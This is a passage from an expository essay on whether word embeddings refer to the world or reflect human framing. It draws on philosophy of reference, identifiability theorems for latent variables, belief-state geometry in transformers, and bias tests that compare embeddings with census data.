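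[e | κ] = [e′ | κ] if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1

Merrill and colleagues prove that the learner can always succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, a condition they call strong transparency. For each expression, the learner checks possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and records the position of the first one that equals the expression. In a language of sums, "2+2" and "1+3" would both get the position of "4".

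The learner can fail if values change with context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages that differ only in a secret number M, which may be infinite. Each program contains a number n and a function, leq(), that returns True if n is less than M. Suppose the learner asks whether leq() and True have the same value when n is 10, 500 and 1,000, and the oracle says yes each time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. The learner would build the same representations in both cases, even though leq() is True at n = 1,001 if M is infinite and False if M is 1,001. Asking more questions doesn't help, because M could always be a finite number larger than any n the learner has tried.

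This impossibility result depends on requiring the learner to be right in all of infinitely many contexts. If n could not exceed a million, the learner could find M with about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues also say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. And the lack of grounding may not cause the failure, which seems to come from finite evidence, as in the problem of "grue". A learner who could run the programs and watch the output would also see only finitely many cases, and couldn't rule out 1,001 either.

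The case where the learner succeeds reveals more about grounding. The learner then has a complete record of which expressions have equal values but no record of what those values are, so "4" is only a position in a list.

### Three cities and the limits of structure

One hopeful reply is that relations among words resemble relations among things closely enough to show which word refers to which thing. Piantadosi and Hill point out that researchers have translated between languages without a dictionary by aligning the two languages' word vectors. A 2023 study by Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, described by Coelho Mollo and Millière, found linear maps between the vectors of 12 language models trained only on text and those of 14 models trained only on images. If word space matches the world equally well, perhaps the octopus could align the two and work out which word refers to coconuts.

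Three cities are enough to show what such a match requires. In January, Toronto averages about −4 °C, Dunedin about 15 °C and Lima about 23 °C. Suppose a model's vectors put the three names in a row in that order.

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell suggested that we know little about the physical world beyond its structure, the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that this amounts to knowing almost nothing. In mathematics, a relation is any set of ordered pairs. For example, the pairs (kettle, cat), (cat, Jupiter) and (kettle, Jupiter) form a relation that puts a kettle, a cat and Jupiter in a row. Three objects have nine ordered pairs and so 2⁹ = 512 relations, which include every possible ranking. The statement "some relation puts these things in a row" is therefore true of any three things, and we can learn from it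 only how many things there are. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Newman when they argue that a structural match can't be enough for reference, because such matches are too easy to find.

It might seem that true sentences would pin things down better than a bare pattern. Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), shows that they don't. Keep the sentences as they are, but move each name to a different city and adjust the relation to match:

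| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Toronto" | Toronto | Dunedin |
| "Dunedin" | Dunedin | Lima |
| "Lima" | Lima | Toronto |
| "is colder than" | (Toronto, Dunedin), (Dunedin, Lima), (Toronto, Lima) | (Dunedin, Lima), (Lima, Toronto), (Dunedin, Toronto) |

"Toronto is colder than Lima" is true on the shifted interpretation because the pair (Dunedin, Toronto) is in the right-hand list. "Lima is colder than Toronto" remains false because the pair (Toronto, Dunedin) isn't in that list. Every other sentence in this small language also keeps its truth value. Adding the sentence "'Toronto' refers to Toronto" wouldn't rule out the shifted interpretation, because someone could shift the interpretation of "refers" too.

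David Lewis answered in the 1980s that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that words refer to the most natural candidates that fit how people use them. For example, having a certain mass is more natural than being grue, and the relation "colder than" is more natural than an arbitrary list of pairs, so the usual interpretation should be the correct one.

The shifted list in the table is the relation of being further south, since Dunedin lies south of Lima and Lima lies south of Toronto. On the shifted interpretation, "Toronto is colder than Lima" could mean that Dunedin is further south than Toronto, which is true and natural. Adding more cities wouldn't rule this out, because one can match any ranking to any other ranking of the same length. Adding more relations would, because a single shift would have to produce something natural for "is colder than", "is richer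 than", "shares a border with" and everything else people write about places, which is very unlikely across thousands of words.

A match between words and things is therefore most informative when the structure is rich and it is already settled which relations in the world count. Researchers who align word vectors with image vectors settle this by choosing the images and a similarity measure. Lewis thought that the natural relations are the ones that count. But natural relations in his sense are close to the objective structure that researchers hope to find in embeddings, so it would be circular to assume that words pick them out and then cite the embeddings as evidence for them.

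### Reference through other speakers

Causes might connect a vector to the world, which structure can't do. If the city of Toronto helped cause people's use of "Toronto", that link exists however anyone interprets sentences about causes. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) develop this idea in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts a friend the same words. Luke is wrong, because Gödel proved it, but the message is still about Peano. The ants' tracks aren't about anyone.

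Luke's beliefs can't explain the difference, since the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. He refers to Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. People who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". The words in a model's training text have histories of this kind too. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a language model never receives mere form, so the argument from form alone fails.

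Whether a model inherits the reference depends on whether it belongs to the speech community. They find it plausible that it does, but don't claim to have proved it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Saul Kripke, a founder of this theory of reference, required this intention, and a model may have no intentions. Luke's case refutes a stronger requirement, that speakers refer to whoever fits their beliefs, but Kripke's requirement is harder to dismiss.

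The two sides may also have different kinds of meaning in mind. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes linguistic meaning, which an expression keeps from one context to another, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate. A model's words could inherit linguistic meaning even if the model doesn't intend to communicate anything. Linguistic meaning would be enough for someone who wants to read facts from an embedding.

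Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make the reference of their words indeterminate. For example, "football" usually refers to soccer in British text and to American football in American text. A static embedding trained on both has a single vector for the word, derived from both histories of use.

### Which cause counts

Every representation has many causes, and a theory of reference has to say which of them the representation is about. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to embeddings. Suppose some state of a brain or an image model becomes active whenever a dog is in view. The dog causes the state, but so does the light reflected from the dog. In poor light, a horse causes it as well. If the state is about whatever causes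 it, then it is about dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, and it is never mistaken. To count the response to the horse as an error, we need some other reason to say the state is about dogs.

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that models are converging on a shared model of reality. Landau and Keren object that comparing models' kernels can't show what the models represent. Two models with identical kernels might both represent dogs, or both represent a category that includes dogs and badly lit horses.

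The same problem makes it hard to separate human framing from the world in text. The high PMI between "snow" and the desert town's name could reflect the town's weather or the news coverage of it. Correlation can't distinguish the two, because they always occur together in this text.

Ruth Millikan proposed in 1984 that a state's content depends on its function, or what the state is for. A rabbit's alarm at shadows is usually false, but rabbits have it because it helped their ancestors escape predators, so on Millikan's theory it represents predators. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact copy of a person, the Swampman, who has no evolutionary history. If only evolution can supply functions, the theory has the odd consequence that nothing in the Swampman's head is about anything. Nicholas Shea (2018) accepts this for the first moments but thinks that learning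 can also supply functions, so the Swampman's states acquire content once he acts, gets feedback and settles into habits that work. A trained network could acquire content in the same way. Shea also gives weight to how later parts of a system use a state, which is why Landau and Keren want researchers to trace how the rest of a network uses a vector.

If a vector's function determines its content, the content of a word2vec vector would fairly clearly be about text. Training favours vectors that separate real word pairs from fake ones, and "snow" does occur with the desert town's name, so the high entry is a success. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that predicting the next word gives a model no function that involves the world. They find one in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which people rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and an algorithm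 adjusts the model toward answers that people would rank highly. After that, they argue, a false answer counts as a failure to perform the model's function.

This works only if the training rewarded truth. Raters can reward only what they believe is true, so when they share a false belief, the training favours the false answer. The model's training history may fit two accounts of its function, stating facts or stating what raters accept, which is the disjunction problem again. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the further doubt that models might be just as successful without referential grounding, in which case their success would be no evidence that they have it.

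Claims about function need more evidence than researchers usually have. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) distinguish whether a mechanism contributes to a system's success now from whether the system retained it for that reason. Researchers can test the present contribution by switching the mechanism off, but they need evidence from the system's history to learn why it was retained. In a pilot on pretrained word vectors, Quigley and Maynard found evidence that a mechanism contributed but couldn't establish why it had been retained. They also count anything an examiner adds as part of the instrument. By that rule, a probe that converts city vectors into January temperatures is part of the researcher's instrument, and so is the interpretation of its output as degrees.

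### Perspective after grounding

Suppose one of these accounts succeeds and the vector for Toronto is about Toronto. If speakers connect the vector to the city, it can also carry their perspective. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that if language models are grounded, it is because people left traces in the relations between words when they referred to things. People leave such traces only for things they talk about, and in categories that suit them. "Weed" refers to real plants, including dandelions, but an observer with no interest in gardens or crops would have little reason to group those plants together.

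The way people come to refer to a thing sometimes has no effect on what the thing is. People used "water" to refer to H₂O long before anyone knew its composition, and chemists from another planet could identify the same substance. But what people say about water can depend partly on facts about people, as when they say it is safe to drink.

Sensor data also reflects a perspective. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything its wearers perceive and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The recordings would contain far more of the world's structure than text does, but the model would have no more direct access to the world than a language model has, and its data would depend on where the wearers looked. People also choose where to put the instruments in a weather station. Meteorologists normally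 keep the thermometer in the shade, between about 1.25 and 2 metres above the ground, so a vector grounded in its readings would describe the air at roughly the height of a person, not the temperature underground, where a mole lives.

Whether a representation refers to something is therefore a separate question from whether it is free of perspective. The bare pattern of three things in a row doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, but it isn't about Toronto, Dunedin and Lima, or anything else. A temperature from the weather station is about Toronto, though it depends on where the thermometer hangs. If we state the conditions of the measurement, it becomes a claim that even the mole could accept, as with the time between the spaceship's flashes. But the vector for "Toronto" doesn't come with those conditions stated.

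## Theorems on what data alone can reveal

The weather and newspapers' habits may both shape the counts behind the vector for "Toronto". Unobserved quantities like these that generate the data are called latent variables. They are identifiable if the data determine them up to harmless changes, such as the order in which they are listed. Mathematicians have proved that latent variables often aren't identifiable, however much data there is, so even unlimited text might not reveal how much the weather and newspapers' habits each contributed to the counts.

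### Two hidden causes and a rotation

Suppose that two things affect what newspapers print about snow in a town: how much snow falls there (s₁) and how interested the local editors are in weather (s₂). Suppose also that the two are independent and that each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The researcher can't observe either of them but has two other figures for each town. The number of snow stories, x₂, rises with both snowfall and interest. The typical depth of snow in those stories, x₁, rises with snowfall but falls with interest, because keen editors report every flurry. On suitable scales:

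x₁ = (s₁ − s₂) / √2

x₂ = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

These equations rotate the axes by 45 degrees. A town with heavy snow and average editors, at s = (2, 0), ends up at x = (1.41, 1.41).

To get back from x to s, the researcher would need some trace of the original axes in the data. But the probability density of two independent standard normal variables is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

which depends only on a town's distance from the centre. Rotation preserves that distance (2² + 0² and 1.41² + 1.41² both come to 4), so x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables too. On a graph, the towns form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. The researcher could conclude that story count and snow depth are themselves the two basic causes, and data from a million more towns would fit that conclusion exactly as well as the truth.

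The rotation problem depends on the latent variables following a bell curve, or normal distribution. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that latent variables with other distributions can be identified when the mixing is linear. Suppose that s₁ and s₂ are instead spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, which also gives them a variance of 1. The towns then fill a square, and rotation turns the square onto its corner. Now x₂ can reach 2.45, but only when s₁ and s₂ are both at their maximum, and then x₁ has to be 0. Since x₁ and x₂ constrain each other, they can't be the independent causes. Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for axes along which the data are independent, would find the original axes here, with only their order, direction and scale undetermined. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out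 that many deep generative models assume normal latent variables, which brings the rotation problem back.

### When the mixing can curve

ICA also depends on the mixing being linear. In a 1998 conference paper, *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that if the mixing can be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions. (Their journal article on the subject followed in 1999.)

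Growth charts show why. Suppose we describe each child in a large group by height and by weight-for-height, the child's weight percentile among children of the same height. At every height, ten percent of children fall below the tenth percentile, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and the percentile together also determine the child's weight. Height and weight-for-height therefore pass every test for being the two independent causes of the data. But so do weight and height-for-weight, and neither pair need correspond to what made the children grow, such as genes and diet.

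The general version of this trick goes back to Darmois in 1952. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, as a consequence, any observed variable could count as an independent component.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) concerns representations in which each number varies with only one factor behind the data, such as the size or position of an object in a picture. It proves a related result: for any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to replace them with new variables that have exactly the same distribution but each depend on all the old ones.

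One can build such a replacement from the rotation. For two latent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, one converts each value to the point with the same percentile on the bell curve, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts back to percentiles. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.82), while (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. So increasing only the first old variable from 0.5 to 0.9 increases both new ones from 0.5 to 0.82. The new variables still fill the square evenly, so its corners no longer reveal the rotation. A representation that is disentangled with respect to the old variables is entangled with respect to the new ones, though the training data are the same.

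Locatello and colleagues also tested how much this matters in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors, using six methods designed to produce disentangled representations. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in how disentangled the results were. Method and settings together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random numbers used in training. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. When they reused settings that had worked well on one set of images on another set, the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model 59 percent of the time, which is not much better than chance.

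The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that some models may naturally find the true variables in real data because of structure in the world. This requires the model's inductive biases to suit the data, and we can't tell from the data alone whether they do.

### What restores identifiability

A researcher who knows something more about each data point can often do better. Suppose the towns are in two countries, and everything in the first is as before. The second has both mountains and deserts, so snowfall there has a variance of 4, and x₁ and x₂ are now correlated, with a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Story count and snow depth, if taken for the basic causes, would be independent in the first country but correlated in the second, and only the original axes are independent in both.

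Hyvärinen and others have extended this idea to curved mixing. The extra information can be a time stamp, a class label or an environment such as the country (*Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning*, 2022). In time-contrastive learning, for example, engineers train a network to tell which stretch of time each observation comes from. Hyvärinen describes this 2016 method on his list of publications as the first for which he and Morioka could prove that it recovers the independent components of a curved mixture.

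*Supercharging Imbalanced Data Learning With Energy-based Contrastive Representation Transfer* (2020) sets out the conditions the proofs need. The latent variables must be independent within each environment, and their distributions must belong to a family described by a fixed number of quantities. With n latent variables and k quantities for each, the researcher needs nk + 1 environments in which those quantities change in sufficiently different ways. Snowfall and editors' interest, each with a mean and a variance, would require five countries. The network must also be flexible enough, and the result holds only in the limit of infinite data. Even then, the network recovers only some function of each latent variable, or possibly a linear mixture of those functions.

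Human framing often violates the independence condition. Editors report snow in the desert town because it hardly ever falls there, so their interest depends on the snowfall. Interventions can help. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2023), Squires and colleagues allow the latent variables to influence one another and prove that one intervention on each is enough to identify them, provided that the influences and the mixing are linear. Without an intervention on every variable, different explanations can fit the same data. When a newspaper closes its weather desk, its coverage changes but the weather does not, so comparing its pages before and after would help separate the two. However, a collection of text rarely includes a record of such changes.

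Another approach replaces extra information with an assumption about how the data arose. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) assume that the process that turns latent variables into data nearly preserves distances. If the latent variables are also independent and not normally distributed, ICA can nearly recover them from the vectors of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The proof requires perfect reconstruction.

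On four sets of images, this recipe scored 0.65 on average for how well each number encoded only a single factor, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. But Nelson and colleagues followed earlier tests in using the known factors to choose among their trained models. So they showed what the recipe can achieve at its best, but not how someone who doesn't know the factors could get the same result.

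They also applied ICA to a large model of microscope images, to separate biology from the effects of particular experiments and laboratories. They trained classifiers to detect cells with an altered gene and tested them on plates not used in training. For the gene MTOR, the chance of ranking an altered cell above an unaltered one rose from 66 percent with the original vectors to 69 percent after a standard rescaling and to 70.5 percent after ICA. A random rotation instead of ICA gave 68 percent. The gain is small, but it appeared for all six genes, and ICA needed no labels to mark which differences came from the laboratory. Laboratory effects are a favourable case because researchers can arrange for them to be independent of the biology, whereas editors don't choose their stories at random.

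### Models that agree with each other

So far, identifying the latent variables has meant finding the ones that produced the data. Nelson and colleagues call this structural identifiability. They distinguish it from statistical identifiability, which requires only that every optimally trained model learn the same representation, whether or not it is correct.

Language models come close to the statistical kind. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove this for a large family of models in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Such a model computes a vector f(x) for the text so far and has a vector g(y) for each possible next word. The probability of word y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), so for any two words:

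f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = ln [ p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) ]

Suppose "cold" is 7.4 times as probable as "warm" after some text x. In every model that gives these probabilities, the dot product of the text vector f(x) with the difference between the two word vectors is then ln 7.4, or about 2. If the vectors have M entries, M independent equations of this kind determine f(x) once the word vectors are fixed. If two models give the same probabilities, their text vectors can therefore differ only by an invertible linear map A, with f(x) = A f′(x).

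The proof requires the text vectors and the differences between word vectors to span all M dimensions. A language model such as GPT-2 can easily meet this requirement because it has about 50,000 words and word parts and far fewer dimensions. The family also includes some contrastive models, which learn to tell which items belong together. Certain contrastive models are provably structurally identifiable up to rotation, but the proof assumes that training pairs vary equally in all directions of the true latent space. Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can check this assumption without already knowing the latent variables.

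In practice, two models never have exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) ask whether models with nearly the same probabilities must have similar representations. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical.

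Two models can have nearly identical outputs but very different vectors, as a counterexample from Nielsen and colleagues shows. In an image classifier, pictures with the same label form a cluster near that label's vector. A second model can have the same clusters in a different arrangement, with each label's vector moved along with its cluster. Both models give the right labels, but trucks may be next to ships in one and next to horses in the other. If the label vectors are long, each model gives the right label almost all the probability, so which wrong label comes second has little effect on the divergence between their outputs. When Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity between the two models' vectors, on a scale where 1 means that they match up to a linear map, never rose above 0.001.

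Two classifiers trained on real photographs showed the same kind of rearrangement. They had nearly equal test losses but a similarity of only 0.55. However, their vectors had just two entries and their KL divergence was above 1, so the experiment doesn't show that large models with nearly identical outputs differ this much. In other tests, wider networks learned more similar representations.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) give a better guarantee in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. If two models' logits (the scores f(x) · g(y) before the model turns them into probabilities) are close, then their vectors must be close up to a linear map. The KL divergence gives only a weak version of this guarantee, because the bound multiplies the divergence by 4(ln τ)²/τ, where τ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words,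 τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

Nielsen and colleagues trained student models to imitate a teacher that recognised 33 kinds of bird and whose vectors also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities in KL divergence recognised the birds at least as well as the teacher did, but linear probes recovered the attributes from their vectors barely better than chance. Students that matched the teacher's logits kept most of the attribute information. So if a probe fails to find a human category in a model's vectors, the cause may be the training objective rather than the data or the world.

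### Similarity needs weights

An unknown linear map can change which items count as similar. For example, two texts with the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a dot product of −3. Multiplying the first coordinate of every text vector by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every word vector by 3 leaves every f(x) · g(y), and therefore every prediction, unchanged. But the two texts now have the vectors (3, 2) and (3, −2), and their dot product is 5. A model's predictions therefore don't determine its kernel, so something else about the training has to determine how much each direction counts.

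In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved the ugly duckling theorem, which shows that similarity always depends on a choice of this kind. The theorem can be illustrated with two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. A property here is any way of dividing the three into those that have it and those that don't. Each bird either has a property or lacks it, so there are 2³ = 8 properties. The two swans share two of them, the one that only they have and the one that all three birds have. Each of the other pairs also shares two, for the same reason. If every property counts equally, the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other. With n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

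The swans are more similar to each other than to the duckling only if some properties count for more than others. Suppose being white, which only swans A and B are, has a weight of 5 and every other property has a weight of 1. The two swans then have a similarity score of 6, and each has a score of 2 with the duckling. If only swan A and the duckling hatched on a Tuesday, giving that property the weight of 5 instead would make them the most similar pair.

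In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) describe embeddings in much the same way. The similarity of two objects is roughly a weighted sum over the attributes they share, with weights that depend on the training data, the objective and the architecture. They suggest that all models share the table of which objects have which attributes. But Watanabe's theorem applies to the table too. Each object has few attributes in the table only because someone or something has already left out nearly all the possible ones. If some attributes are privileged independently of any observer, as David Lewis thought, the table could still be objective. Huh and colleagues argue that PMI gives many learners the same weights, but those weights come from whatever process produced the data, including the editors' choices.

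In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman used "grue" to argue that data cannot settle which properties to count. A thing is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. "Bleen" has the same definition with the colors swapped. People often object that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" needs a date, because a green thing is either grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before then.

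Goodman proposed that we prefer words people have already used successfully in predictions, which would make the choice depend on human history. There may also be a reason that depends less on that history. A spectrometer can sort green things from blue ones without using dates, but a device that sorts grue things from the rest needs the date when someone first observed each one. This makes it plausible that observers with quite different histories would also settle on something like "green", though it isn't a proof, because a grue speaker could still insist on an equally odd description of the spectrometer.

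### Is an inductive bias a perspective?

A learner's inductive bias is its preferences among hypotheses that fit the data. Every learner needs one, because any data fit many hypotheses. An inductive bias resembles a point of view in that it comes with the learner, differs between learners and settles questions that the data leave open.

Unlike a place to stand, a bias can be wrong. Nobody is mistaken just for being in Lima, but a learner that preferred "grue" would expect emeralds first observed after 2050 to be blue. Observing new emeralds after 2050 would show whether it was right, at least for that date. Nelson and colleagues' assumption about distances is also a claim about how the data arose, and it may be false. "Assumption" seems a better word than "perspective" for biases of this kind. When networks recover known physical variables from raw data, that is some evidence that their biases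 suit the physical world.

The rotated axes are different, because no future data about story counts and snow depths could favour one pair over the other. If a learner prefers one pair anyway and reports it as the true causes, that choice reflects only the learner. It could instead report only what the two descriptions share, such as a town's distance from the average, which is 2 for the snowy town on either set of axes. That claim wouldn't depend on the learner's preference, but it also wouldn't show whether the town is unusual because of its weather or its editors.

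### What an ideal predictor represents

Even a learner with exactly the right hypothesis still has to work out what state the world is in from what it has observed so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) study this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. (A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and its residual stream is the running vector that each layer adds to.)

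One of their examples is a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. An observer knows how the machine works but not where it is in the cycle, so at first each position has a probability of one third. Suppose the observer sees a 1. A 1 was certain if the machine was due to print the fixed 1, had a probability of one half if it was due to print the random symbol, and was impossible if it was due to print the fixed 0. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 that the observer saw the fixed 1 rather than a random one, so the next symbol will be random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

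In general, let η be the list of probabilities before a symbol x, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table of the chances of printing x and moving from each state to each other state. The new list, called a belief state, is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to 1. For the machine this gives:

| Symbols seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random symbol is next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
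|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of these belief states give the same chance for the next symbol but differ about later symbols. An observer who has seen 0, 1 knows that the symbol after next will be 0, while one who has seen nothing does not. A model trained only to predict the next symbol still benefits from distinguishing such states, because the difference affects its later predictions.

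Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of machines like this and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the transformers' vectors. For a machine with three hidden states, called Mess3, the theory predicts that the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The regression found a close copy of this fractal on a plane in the network's 64-dimensional space. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression alone had not created the fractal. In another machine, many belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the representations there matched distances between the belief states well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). For this machine, Shai and colleagues found the belief states only when they combined the vectors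 from all the layers.

These machines had at most five hidden states and three symbols. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks update their beliefs by the formula. Someone has since hand-built a transformer that solves one of the tasks without representing the belief states linearly. Later work found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski and colleagues traced how attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier symbols, approximates the belief updates.

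The hidden states have the same identifiability problem, since infinitely many machines can produce the same stream of symbols. Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn the smallest description that predicts the stream, which may not be the machine that produced it.

A belief state also depends on what the observer has seen. Suppose the machine has just printed 0, 1, 1. Someone who saw all three symbols knows that the next one is 0. Someone who saw only the last symbol gives 0 a probability of 2/3. Both observers reason perfectly, but they represent the same machine state differently. An optimal predictor therefore represents the world as known from a position, even if it has no senses, language or interests. Each observer can accept the other's probabilities once told what the other saw, just as the spaceship's crew can accept the time measured on Earth.

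With this machine the difference soon disappears, because anyone who sees three symbols in a row knows exactly where the machine is in its cycle. The difference never disappears completely with Mess3, since every hidden state can produce every symbol and no observer ever becomes certain of the state.

Ordinary text seems closer to Mess3, and its hidden state includes the writer. Shai and colleagues suggest that a language model has to infer both the kind of user who is writing and what that user is likely to say next. If a text begins "It is snowing here this July", a good predictor should assign a higher probability to the writer being in a place like Dunedin, because the writer's location affects which words are likely to follow. Its vector would then carry information about both the weather and the writer, but only as much as those few words support.

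## Embeddings compared with measured social and everyday facts

Text alone can't show how much of a vector comes from the world and how much comes from the people who wrote the text. But people have measured some facts without relying on text. Statistical offices publish the share of nurses who are women, and a farmer can count black sheep. Researchers can compare vectors with these figures, and any mismatch may come from human framing.

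### Flowers, names and occupations

In the Implicit Association Test, psychologists time people as they pair words. Most people are faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the reverse. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapts this test to vectors, replacing response times with the cosine of two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

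Their Word Embedding Association Test takes two sets of target words, X and Y (such as flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (such as pleasant and unpleasant words). The association of a single word w is

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

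Here is a small example with invented cosines:

| Word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| daisy | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| moth | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.40. The standard deviation of the four associations is 0.21, so d is about 1.9. To test whether this difference could be due to chance, one divides the same four words between two groups of two in every possible way. Only the true split, out of six, gives a difference of 0.40, so a random split would match it one time in six. Caliskan and colleagues used 25 flowers and 25 insects, and a random split would have matched their result less than once in ten million tries.

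Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, a static embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (d = 1.50). European American first names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (d = 1.41), and men's names were closer to career words while women's were closer to family words (d = 1.81). They found every human association they tried to reproduce. They warn against comparing these effect sizes with those from human studies, because words take the place of participants in this test.

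They then measured how much closer each of 50 occupation words was to words for women than to words for men, and compared the results with women's share of each occupation in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For first names that both men and women have, the same measure had a correlation of 0.84 with census figures from 1990.

The same vectors contain a harmless preference for flowers, a prejudice about names and a fairly accurate labour statistic, all measured as differences between cosines with nearly the same formula. Nobody could tell from the vectors alone that labour statistics would confirm the association of "nurse" with women, or that the association between a name and unpleasant words is a fact about the people who write about those who have that name.

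A weakness of the effect size, d, is that tiny differences can make it large if they are consistent. If every association in the table were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would be too, and d would still be 1.9. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) cautions that d may reflect how an embedding happens to spread out its vectors, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) found gender associations throughout the wider vocabulary of two common embeddings, which is evidence against the suspicion that the word lists were chosen to give a result.

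The occupation result is checked against outside labour figures, but a correlation can't show whether the vectors exaggerate. Suppose women hold 70, 60, 40 and 30 percent of the jobs in four occupations, and writers describe them as if the shares were 90, 70, 30 and 10. Every departure from an even split is doubled, yet the correlation between the two lists is exactly 1. Cosines aren't percentages, so a researcher has to convert them by fitting them to the same labour figures, and the fit removes the doubling. A correlation of 0.90 shows that the vectors put occupations in roughly the right order at roughly the right relative distances.

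### A century of census data

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) made the same kind of comparison over time. They used nine embeddings, each trained on American text from one decade between 1910 and 1990, and measured how much nearer each occupation word was to words for women than to words for men. In every decade, this difference correlated significantly with women's share of the occupation in the census. As women entered these occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average difference also shifted toward women.

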